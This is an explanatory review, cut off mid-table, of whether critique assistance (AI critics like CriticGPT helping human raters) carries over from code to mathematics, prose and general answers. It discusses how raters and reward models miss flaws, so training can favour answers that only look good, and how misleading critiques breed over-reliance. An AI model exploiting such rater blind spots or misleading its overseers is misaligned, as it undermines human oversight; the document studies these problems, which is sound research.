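# Whether critique assistance gains on code carry over to prose, mathematics and open-ended answers

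## What critique assistance is and what it would mean for its gains to carry over

Critique assistance is a technique for helping people judge the output of language models. A model called the critic reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique describing what is wrong with the answer. The critique usually consists of several comments, each attached to a particular part of the answer. A rater, a person paid to judge such answers, reads the critique before or while deciding how good the answer is.

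Critique assistance is a technique from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to summaries in 2022 and to computer code in 2024, and the work on code is its best-known success. Critiques of code are easier to check because a bug usually sits on a particular line, and someone can often run the program to see whether the critique is right. Flaws in a summary, a proof or a piece of advice are harder to locate and test, so a gain on code may or may not carry over to them.

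### How ratings train a model

Most chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to questions. Second, they collect judgements from raters and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

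Usually, a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks a preference, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". To turn these preferences into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, a rater prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

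That calculation doesn't include correctness. As Lambert points out, the preferred answer is only better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. The reward model therefore learns the raters' mistakes. Random mistakes do limited damage because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worry more about errors that raters make consistently. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of flaw, the reward model won't learn to penalise it, and training can favour answers that look good but contain it.

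Raters miss flaws for ordinary reasons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists limited time, lapses in attention and payment per item, which rewards haste. Raters may also lack information, for instance when judging a program they can't run. Some tasks are too hard for them even with plenty of time, and a wrong answer can get a good mark by sounding confident. Lambert adds biases towards long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and flattery. As models become more accurate, their mistakes become subtler and harder to catch, as OpenAI notes in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of its code critic.

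Developers also often have a model do the rating. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, and a model's less than a cent, but says that human data is still in use in 2026 and that leading companies regard it as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while model judgements are consistent but biased. A human rater who reads a model's critiques falls somewhere between the two. The critic may make the rater's attention more consistent but also pass on its own blind spots. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this risk for its own method.

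### Why checking a flaw should be easier than finding it

The case for critiques rests on the assumption, which Saunders and colleagues state directly, that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. A rater looking for errors in a 200-line program has to consider every line, but a rater who reads that line 140 divides by a number that can be zero only needs to check that line and where the number comes from.

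Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, formalize this idea by defining a critique as a claim of error together with a witness, which is evidence that lets a checker with limited resources settle the claim. A witness can be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test or a contradiction between two sentences. A reader who can't certify a 50-page proof can often still check whether one step follows from the step before it. A valid witness shows that the answer is wrong, but if the critics don't produce one, the answer may still be wrong, because a stronger critic might find one.

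Saunders and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Some problems are hard to solve although anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a large sudoku. Computer scientists call this class NP. Ordinary rating resembles it, because the model searches for an answer and the human only checks. Once answers become too long or too difficult to check directly, that arrangement fails. A critic changes the rater's task. A good answer is now one for which no critique holds up, so the problem becomes

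$$\exists a\ \forall c:\ \text{the rater, on checking critique } c \text{ of answer } a, \text{ rejects it.}$$

Problems of this form belong to a class one level above NP, which theorists believe is strictly larger than NP. In principle, a rater who can check single critiques could therefore supervise answers they could not check in full. But the analogy optimistically assumes that the critic finds a flaw whenever one exists and that the rater never misjudges a critique.

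The assumption also has exceptions, and they account for much of the doubt about whether the gains carry over beyond code. Marro and colleagues exclude subjective evaluation from their framework because it supplies no checkable witness. OpenAI observes that real mistakes are sometimes spread over many parts of an answer, so the critic can't point to a single place. When a critique identifies an omission, such as a character's illness missing from a summary, a rater can confirm it by finding the illness in the story but must still decide whether a good summary needed to include it. Saunders and colleagues also mention questions where evaluation is no easier than the original task. To judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a rater may have to answer complex economic questions, which can themselves depend on climate predictions.

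Critiques are better suited to flaws that raters miss through inattention than to flaws they miss because they lack the relevant knowledge. A rater without that knowledge benefits only if the critique includes evidence they can assess. Otherwise, they have to take the critique on trust instead of the answer.

### Three kinds of transfer

The question "does it work outside code?" can mean three things.

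- Transfer of the critic: a critic trained on one kind of task finds real flaws in another kind. For example, a critic trained on Python programs reads an answer about the French Revolution and correctly objects to a date.
- Transfer of the method: a critic built for the new task helps raters there as critics helped on code. For example, a team trains a new critic on mathematical proofs, and raters who read its critiques overlook fewer broken steps.
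- Transfer to judgements: finding more flaws leads raters to more accurate final verdicts. For example, a rater who learns of two errors in a summary goes on to pick the better of two summaries more often.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. A code critic could be useless on proofs even if a critic built for proofs does well. Either critic could find many real flaws without improving the verdicts.

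Critique assistance may leave raters better informed without improving their judgments. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge assuming that if raters catch more bugs, the resulting data should train a better model. They say the ideal experiment would train models with and without critique assistance and compare the results, but they set it aside as too expensive. The assumption is open to doubt. When a rater compares two imperfect answers and the critic finds six faults in each, the rater still has to decide which faults matter more, which was the original difficulty. A critic can also find fault with a good answer, and Saunders and colleagues warn that raters may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a good critique of a poor one.

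### How an experimenter can know that a flaw is real

Measuring any of this requires a standard other than the opinions of the raters under test. The firmest standards are test suites for programs and answer keys for multiple-choice questions. They determine whether a whole answer counts as correct, but they are less useful for judging a critic's individual comments. A failed test shows that the program has an error, but not whether the critic identified it. A test suite can also miss errors that its writers did not anticipate.

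The experimenter can instead have someone insert an error into an existing answer and write down what the error is. Anyone can then compare a critique with that note to see whether the critic caught the error. McAleese and colleagues prefer this to using untouched answers, because raters may be unable to verify an obscure complaint or to notice an important problem that a critique leaves out. Many untouched answers also contain no serious flaw.

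Planting errors also has drawbacks. The errors people insert may differ from the mistakes models make, and experiments often plant only one at a time. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge the design of machine-learning experiments, uses single planted flaws for control, and its discussion describes the resulting accuracies as optimistic estimates for real scientific work. The note also records only the planted flaw, so it cannot be used to check whether any other problem the critic reports is real.

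Where neither method is available, experimenters turn to better-informed people. In the design that Saunders and colleagues sketch, these people supply the standard, and less knowledgeable people act as the raters who receive help. The groups can differ in expertise or only in time. For example, one group might have a day to spend on an answer that the other must judge in ten minutes.

How useful this standard is depends on the task. When a mathematician and a student disagree about a step in a proof, there is a correct answer and the mathematician probably has it. When someone wants advice on whether to leave a secure job, an employment lawyer can correct a mistake about notice periods but has no special authority on how much that person should value security. The more a judgement depends on such values, the less of it extra knowledge can settle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an account of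 building a large collection of preference judgements, describes pairs of answers so ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context that even trained annotators struggled to say which was better. Saunders and colleagues suggest that on subjective tasks it may be impossible to write an answer that can't be criticised, at least until someone specifies how to resolve disagreements.

This limits what an experiment can detect. If two experts agree on only 70 of 100 pairs, a rater as good as either will also match a given expert on about 70. If raters move closer to the experts after reading a critique, they may have become more accurate, or they may only have learned the experts' tastes.

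### Recall, precision and the share of misses removed

Recall and precision describe the quality of a critique. Recall is the share of the real flaws in an answer that the critique reports. Precision is the share of everything the critique reports that is a real flaw. A false alarm, which McAleese and colleagues call a hallucinated bug, is a reported flaw that does not exist. A nitpick is a true but unimportant complaint.

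Precision depends on whether nitpicks count as real flaws. Suppose an answer has five flaws that matter, and a critique makes eight comments: four that each identify a different one of those flaws, three nitpicks and one false alarm. Recall is four in five, or 80%. Precision is seven in eight if nitpicks count as real flaws and four in eight if they don't. McAleese and colleagues group nitpicks with false alarms, which is sensible when the aim is to save a rater's time. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a paper on captioning video, requires critiques to be accurate and complete, which are similar to precision and recall. It also requires them to be constructive, meaning that they explain how to fix the fault. This matters more for rewriting an answer than for rating it.

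Raising a critic's recall tends to lower its precision, because a longer list of objections is more likely to include both the real flaw and invented ones. High recall is therefore unimpressive by itself, since a critic that objected to every line would miss very little.

To compare gains between tasks, it helps to express them as the share of misses removed:

$$\text{share of misses removed} = \frac{\text{misses without critiques} - \text{misses with critiques}}{\text{misses without critiques}}$$

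The unassisted baseline is the number of flaws that raters miss without critiques, and it should come from comparable raters working on the same answers. Suppose unassisted raters miss 40 of 100 flaws and assisted raters miss 30. Critiques then remove a quarter of the misses (10/40). An experimenter could report the same result as a rise in flaws caught from 60 to 70, a gain of a sixth.

The figure can be compared only between experiments that use the same kind of measure. A quarter fewer missed flaws is not equivalent to a quarter fewer wrong verdicts, because a rater who does nothing misses every planted flaw, while one who flips a coin between two answers is wrong only half the time. The starting point also matters. A fall from 4 misses to 3 is also a reduction of a quarter, but it prevents one error where the earlier example prevented ten. A count of missed flaws also leaves out false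 alarms. Some experiments ask people which of two critiques they prefer, and a share of misses can't be calculated from those preferences.

An average can also hide over-reliance, where raters do worse than they would alone because they followed a model that was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the danger that a rater given the answer with a persuasive explanation may come to defer every time, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) contrasts over-reliance with appropriate trust, which here means accepting sound critiques and rejecting unsound ones. Suppose a critic is right about 80 answers in 100 and misleading about the other 20. Working alone, raters judge 60 of the 80 and 15 of the 20 correctly. With critiques, they judge 72 and 9 correctly.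 Total errors fall by 24%, from 25 to 19, but errors on the answers where the critic is misleading more than double, from 5 to 11.

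## Code: the result the other cases are measured against

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques of Python programs. McAleese and colleagues, who built it, give three reasons for choosing code. OpenAI planned to have a model do much of its alignment research, and such a model would do a lot of programming. Buggy code from chatbots was already a practical risk. Code also allows what they call "crisp" evaluation, because it is somewhat easier than in open-ended conversation to settle whether a reported problem is real and important.

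In the main example in "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs", ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the same test, which anyone can confirm with an example such as "/safedir2". If critiques help anywhere, they should help with flaws this easy to confirm, so code is a favorable case to compare the others against.

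### How OpenAI trained the critic

The programs came from the data OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. The researchers picked answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The raters were contractors from the pool that also rates ChatGPT's answers.

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT program to introduce a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also runs an existing critic on the program three times, and at least one of the three critiques should miss the bug. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, both for the critics and for the research team.
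2. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug description. The contractor scores each from 1 to 7 on several questions: whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it is, and how good it is overall compared with the others.
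3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
5. When the trained critic reviews a new program, a search procedure makes it write many candidate critiques and picks one.

The search works by forcing the critic to quote a passage of the program and comment on it. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic quote another passage. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the procedure selects the one with the highest value of

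$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which raises recall and lowers precision. OpenAI could therefore adjust the balance between recall and precision without retraining the critic. At the standard setting, a critique quotes about four passages. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for raters.

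Training the critic made a large difference. By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary ChatGPT model would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match the trained critic's record on planted bugs, even when the critic didn't use the search.

### Why the planted bug mattered

Step 2 only works if contractors can tell a good critique from a bad one, and without a known bug they often couldn't. McAleese and colleagues measured how often different contractors agreed when comparing the same critiques. When the program was an ordinary ChatGPT answer that had received a low rating, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Agreement improved significantly when the program contained a planted bug and the contractors had a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique had caught that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

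So judgments about code critiques were clear-cut partly because OpenAI made them so. People with years of Python experience still disagreed about the quality of critiques of short programs until someone told them what problems there were to find.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also trained critics only on critiques of unmodified code. Those critics did much worse, both on planted bugs and on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The gap was so wide that they didn't present human ratings, so the comparison relies on automated ratings in which GPT-4 imitated the human evaluation. The researchers suspect that disagreements among the contractors gave the reward model poor training data, which held back the critic.

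Planting bugs also had a drawback. Before the search step was added, the trained critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Anyone building a critic for another task in the same way should expect it to favour the kinds of flaw that the people planting them thought of. Those people must also be able to insert flaws that others will accept as flaws, which is harder in an essay than in a program.

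### What the critic caught and what people added

OpenAI tested the critic on two sets of programs, one with planted bugs and one with natural bugs, which were mistakes ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed during ordinary rating. The natural bugs were less severe on average and easier to find, as one would expect of bugs a person had already found.

For the human baseline, contractors reviewed programs without a critic. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. This was a serious attempt at review, although McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely do better. On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The researchers attributed the contractors' shortfall mainly to making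 fewer comments, a problem that a critique is well suited to fix, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

On natural bugs, other contractors compared the resulting critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critique to the unassisted human's in 62.8% of comparisons, and the critique of a human working with CriticGPT to the unassisted human's in 60.4%. McAleese and colleagues give 69% confidence intervals of a little over two percentage points either way. The more usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide and would still exclude 50%.

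The gain is therefore real but moderate, and it is in the quality of critiques, since nobody in these comparisons graded the program itself.

It is unclear from the two percentages how much the human contributed. In the assisted condition, OpenAI filled in the contractor's review form with CriticGPT's comments, which the contractor could keep, edit, delete or add to. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The assisted reviews were much more comprehensive than unassisted ones, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's critiques alone.

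Assisted reviews contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own, and this held at the same level of comprehensiveness, whatever the setting of $\lambda$. Contractors working without the critic reported the fewest false alarms and nitpicks, but they also reported fewer of the real problems than contractors who used it.

Some false alarms are hard to reject. In one published sample, CriticGPT warned that a short encryption program imported a library under a name that could clash with an outdated, insecure one, and that the program didn't check whether anyone had tampered with the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critique's comments is a hallucinated bug, without saying which. Both warnings sound plausible, and a rater who doesn't know the library would have to look it up.

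### Choosing the correct program

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to what a rater does when producing training data. McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition-style programming problems many times, then used the problems' test suites to form pairs of one passing and one failing program. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to say which program was correct, and they couldn't run the code. Some also saw a critique of each program.

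Results were slightly better with critiques, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe their findings in this setting as "broadly negative".

McAleese and colleagues suspect the explanation is that far more computation went into producing the programs than into critiquing them. The problems had to be hard enough for contractors to struggle, and ChatGPT seldom solved problems that hard, so getting a passing program took many attempts. The critic got one attempt at each program and couldn't spot the bugs in the failing ones. They did not try giving the critic much more computation. They also found that contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, which leaves plenty of room for a better critic to help.

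This explanation is plausible, and other differences from the main study also make the null result less damaging than it looks. The critic was an early version without the search procedure. The contractors had less than half the time that reviewers typically took in the main study, and they could no longer run the program, which is the most direct way to check a reported bug. A 2026 critic might well do better.

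But the task was also harder to help with. In the main study, every program contained a bug, and a good critique reported it. Here, one program in each pair was correct, and the critic wrote about both. If it raised plausible objections to each, the contractor still had to decide which were sound. OpenAI found no clear gain in the one setting where it could check the contractors' verdicts against a known answer, so the code result that the other cases have to match is only a gain in flaws found.

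### Whether reviewers with a critic find more

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) independently tested whether assistance helps reviewers find more flaws, and its result was less favourable. The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 experienced developers. The developers did a third of the reviews without assistance and another third starting from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. For the remaining third, the researchers wrote a review listing every planted problem and told the developers that it was automatically generated.

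Developers working alone and developers given the GPT-4 review both found a median of 50% of the planted problems, so the share of misses removed was zero on this measure. The assisted developers wrote longer reviews that listed more problems, an average of 11.8 against 7.7, but two outside developers judged GPT-4's additional findings to be less severe than the planted problems. The assisted developers also saved no time, because they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

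The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had accepted those and then found half of the rest, matching their rate when working alone, they would have reached about 70%. They may have fallen short partly because the problems GPT-4 missed were also hard for people. But Tufano and colleagues also found that assisted developers tended to stay on the lines the review had commented on, while unassisted developers searched more widely and differed more from one another. They suggest showing the automated review only after the human has finished.

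The experiment is small. The estimated effect of the GPT-4 review is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a halving or a doubling of the odds of finding a given problem. Most of the planted problems also concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and fewer were outright bugs than in OpenAI's study.

Even so, in both studies people with a critic found roughly what the critic had found. Developers who received the complete list of planted problems usually reported all of them, those who received 42% of the problems ended near 50%, and OpenAI's contractors with CriticGPT's help were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT alone. This pattern suggests that critique assistance helps people catch more flaws when the critic is clearly better than they are, and otherwise does little.

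Critics have improved a great deal since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from the history of public software projects and had AI agents review the changes that introduced them. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. The original human reviewers had missed half of the bugs, which came to light only later. The Opus 5 agent caught 64.2% of these.

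If developers had acted on every correct comment from the agent, they would have avoided nearly two thirds of these known misses. No developers took part, though, and the measure ignores false alarms. The agents also did much worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. A repeat of the Tufano experiment with a 2026 agent would probably show that the agent helps reviewers find more flaws, at least in small programs.

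### The reviewer OpenAI deployed

OpenAI has since replaced CriticGPT with an automated reviewer trained as part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the new reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, and say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code. In their tests, the two abilities together helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. As of October 2025, the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 outside pull requests (changes to a codebase proposed for review) a day.

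The deployed reviewer puts precision ahead of recall, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make comments for which the following quantity is high:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here the $C$ terms are the work a correct comment saves, the work of checking a comment, and the damage a false alarm does. Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does damage equal to another twenty minutes of work. A comment with an 80% chance of being right then saves 34 minutes on average (48 − 10 − 4). One with a 20% chance loses 14 minutes on average (12 − 10 − 16), although a critic that left it out would sometimes miss a real bug.

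OpenAI trains its coding models with separate automated checks that prioritize catching mistakes. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable there because nobody has to read each one. The deployed reviewer therefore helps a developer who is deciding what to do with a change and usually knows the code, whereas CriticGPT was built to help a rater.

OpenAI measures its code reviewer's success by how developers respond to its comments. Inside the company, developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. Developers act on 46% of comments on changes that Codex wrote and 53% of those on changes that people wrote. Studies of other tools and projects report lower rates for AI reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers accepted 36.4% of the comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewing tool.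 *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

These percentages don't measure how many comments were correct, because authors can follow a mistaken comment when that is quicker than arguing with it, and can easily dismiss a correct one. In a talk, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, described several comments from the reviewer that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

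That casts some doubt on the assumption that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. The assumption may still hold, since finding the same bug unaided could have taken far longer than an hour. But a rater with 20 minutes for the whole task would have rejected those comments.

Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer accepted changes have later needed bug fixes. This result bears on final decisions, but they give no figure or comparison group. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI have already begun to do so.

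### Human studies from 2026

Surveys are mixed on whether such tools relieve reviewers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to use AI review, which would hide a benefit. These results are self-reported, and the study did not test whether reviews became more accurate.

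Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) did measure verdicts, in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions with model-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was correct. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

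Some assertions came with a model-written comment explaining in English what they checked. These comments did not improve accuracy overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than exact ones, and they made programmers more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

The comments described the assertions and did not list their flaws, so the experiment did not test critique assistance. A critique that named the input on which an assertion fails would have given the programmers a case to test. The experiment still shows that programmers can misjudge even a one-line check on a short function, and that a plausible explanation from a model can make them more confident but no more accurate.

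## The code critic on general assistant answers

OpenAI trained CriticGPT almost entirely on critiques of Python programs, but also tried it on ordinary ChatGPT answers. McAleese and colleagues took a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of the tasks did not involve code. CriticGPT wrote one critique of each answer, and whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view.

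In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. When OpenAI had second contractors rate "flawless" answers without any critique, these contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

OpenAI used CriticGPT without its search step. This version reports fewer problems but is more often right about the ones it reports. With the search step, CriticGPT would probably have flagged more answers, and contractors would probably have upheld a smaller share of the flags.

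### What the 24% and the 6% count

The two percentages have different denominators. The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% is a share of all the answers that contractors rated a second time. If the critic flags a fraction $f$ of the "flawless" answers, it uncovers serious problems in $0.24 \times f$ of the whole set. This equals the second raters' 6% when

$$f = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 0.25.$$

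Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic flags 100 of them, contractors would mark down 24. If it flags 500, they would mark down 120. Second raters reviewing all 1,000 without critiques would mark down about 60. McAleese and colleagues don't report $f$, the fraction flagged, so we can't tell whether the critic uncovered more bad answers than a full second round of rating would.

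Whatever $f$ is, a hundred reviews of answers the critic flagged produce 24 markdowns, compared with six from a hundred reviews of randomly chosen "flawless" answers. Human judgements cost far more than a model's, so a developer who can pay to re-check only part of a dataset should start with the flagged answers. OpenAI narrowed the selection further by giving priority to answers whose critiques its reward model had scored highly. Contractors then caught problems more often, and the critiques contained fewer invented ones.

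The critiques' effect on the contractors who read them is harder to determine. Flagged answers are presumably worse than average, so contractors would have marked down more than 6% of them even without the critiques. If they would have marked down 15%, for example, the critic's choice of answers would explain the rise from 6% to 15%, and reading the critiques would explain the rest. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by having other contractors rate the flagged answers without the critiques.

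There was also no answer key, so a contractor who read a plausible objection may have marked down an answer that deserved its rating. This is more likely when there is no program to run. Contractors may also have dismissed some sound complaints among the other 76%. The 6% is uncertain too, because some of the second raters' low marks will have been mistakes or differences in taste. Nobody knows how many of the "flawless" answers were really flawed, so the share of flawed answers that the critic caught can't be calculated.

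OpenAI doesn't give separate results for code and other tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether the critic's skill carried over from code. If 30% of the flagged answers were code and contractors upheld half of those flags, they would have needed to uphold only about 13% of the others to reach 24% overall. The critic could therefore have been much weaker outside code than it was on average.

OpenAI also didn't report how well ordinary ChatGPT would have done as the critic. ChatGPT can criticise answers without special training, and CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint. CriticGPT's reward model was also trained partly on ordinary ChatGPT preference data. The code critic was useful on general answers, but that ability may come from its general training, and training on code may have added little.

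### Critics tested outside their training subject

Experiments without human raters can supply some of the missing comparisons, because they use tasks with answer keys and often include an untrained critic. In most of them, a critic comments on an answer, a model revises it, and the researchers count how many revised answers are correct.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL on 18,820 programming problems. They rewarded the critic when a model read its critique and then wrote a program that passed the tests. The model solved 7.9% of hard competition problems without a critic, 8.4% with critiques from an untrained version of the critic, and 11.8% with critiques from CTRL.

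Xie and colleagues tested CTRL beyond code on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which a model must pick the better of two answers to questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. CTRL wrote several critiques of each answer, all ending in a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and its choice was the answer with more "correct" verdicts. It chose the right answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

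CTRL's overall score was about level with those of stronger general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CTRL did better on the coding questions, so it was probably somewhat behind on the rest. The score shows that a code critic can judge other answers better than chance, but a capable model can do that without critic training, so the score doesn't measure what CTRL gained from training on code.

*RefCritic* allows that calculation, although in the opposite direction. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on mathematics problems, rewarding them for correct verdicts and for advice that led to correct revisions. They then tested the critics on programming problems and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round of critique and revision. In each row, the critic and the answering model started out as the same model.

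| Model | Test | No critic | Untrained critic | Critic trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 14.4 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LiveCodeBench (code) | 18.9 | 20.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPQA (science) | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 49.1 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench (code) | 51.0 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
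| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA (science) | 58.7 | 57.7 | 59.3 |

Training the critic added more than six points in mathematics and about two in code, compared with using an untrained critic. Roughly 30% of the gain carried over from mathematics to code, although points on the two tests aren't strictly equivalent. Comparing the trained critic with no critic would overstate the transfer, since an untrained critic already produced about half of the improvement on code.

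On science questions, the critic's verdicts carried over better than its advice. Tang and colleagues also generated 16 answers per question, had the critic discard those it judged wrong, and took the most common remaining answer. With the DeepSeek model, this raised accuracy on GPQA from 61.6% to 65.1%, while using the untrained critic lowered it to 60.6%.

A critic seems to help less on subjects further from the one it was trained on. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) also trained critics on mathematics in *Critique-RL*, and report an average gain of 9.0 points on tests related to the training data and 5.7 on two others. Most of the 5.7 comes from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, where accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, which includes physics, engineering and finance, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%.

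Even a change of programming language may reduce the benefit. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes a critic that guides coding agents and was trained only on work in Python. The critic raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.1 points on a Python test and by 2.0 points on a test covering nine other languages. The tests differ in more than language, so this comparison is rough.

*CritICL* (2026), whose method draws on a bank of critiques describing typical mistakes, offers an explanation for partial transfer. Some mistakes, such as skipping a step or overlooking a constraint, occur in both mathematics and science, while others, such as misapplying a formula, are more subject-specific. On mathematics problems, average accuracy was 59.7% with a bank of mathematics critiques, 58.4% with science critiques and 59.5% with a mixture.

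If the same is true of CriticGPT, training on code should help it detect that a travel plan exceeds the user's budget. The training shouldn't help much with a wrong date in an answer about the French Revolution, because the critic will catch that error only if it has already learned the correct date.

Some evidence of stronger transfer from code comes from reward models, which produce a score but no critique for a rater to check. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On a standard test of reward models, it outscored an existing model, SkyworkRM-8B, by 3.3 points on code, 2.4 on chat and 4.9 on mathematics. This suggests that learning to judge code can improve judgement elsewhere.

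In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write programs and, in a fifth of the exercises, to judge whether an existing program was correct. Its average score on four kinds of logic puzzle rose from 46.7% to 52.8%. Training only on writing programs raised it to 48.8%, so practice in judging code seems to have helped with the puzzles.

But the model was solving those puzzles, not criticising answers. Ruan and colleagues also had it write ten programs for each problem in a coding test and critique each program 64 times, then picked the program it most often called correct. This didn't improve its results. A model may find its own mistakes especially hard to see, but the experiment suggests that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better critic.

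### Training one critic on several tasks

Developers don't have to rely on a code critic's skill carrying over, since they can train a critic on the other tasks too. The difficulty is deciding which critiques to reward when there are no tests to run. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, did it by looking at what happened after the critique. A model revised its answer five times in response to each critique, and a judge model compared every revision with the original. The reward was the share of revisions the judge preferred, with a tie counting as half:

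$$\text{critique utility} \approx \frac{\text{revisions preferred} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all revisions}}.$$

They trained critics on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code together, then tested them on new prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. For a critic based on Llama 3 8B, critique utility rose on every task:

| Task | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
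| Dialogue | 75.8% | 87.0% | 11.2 |
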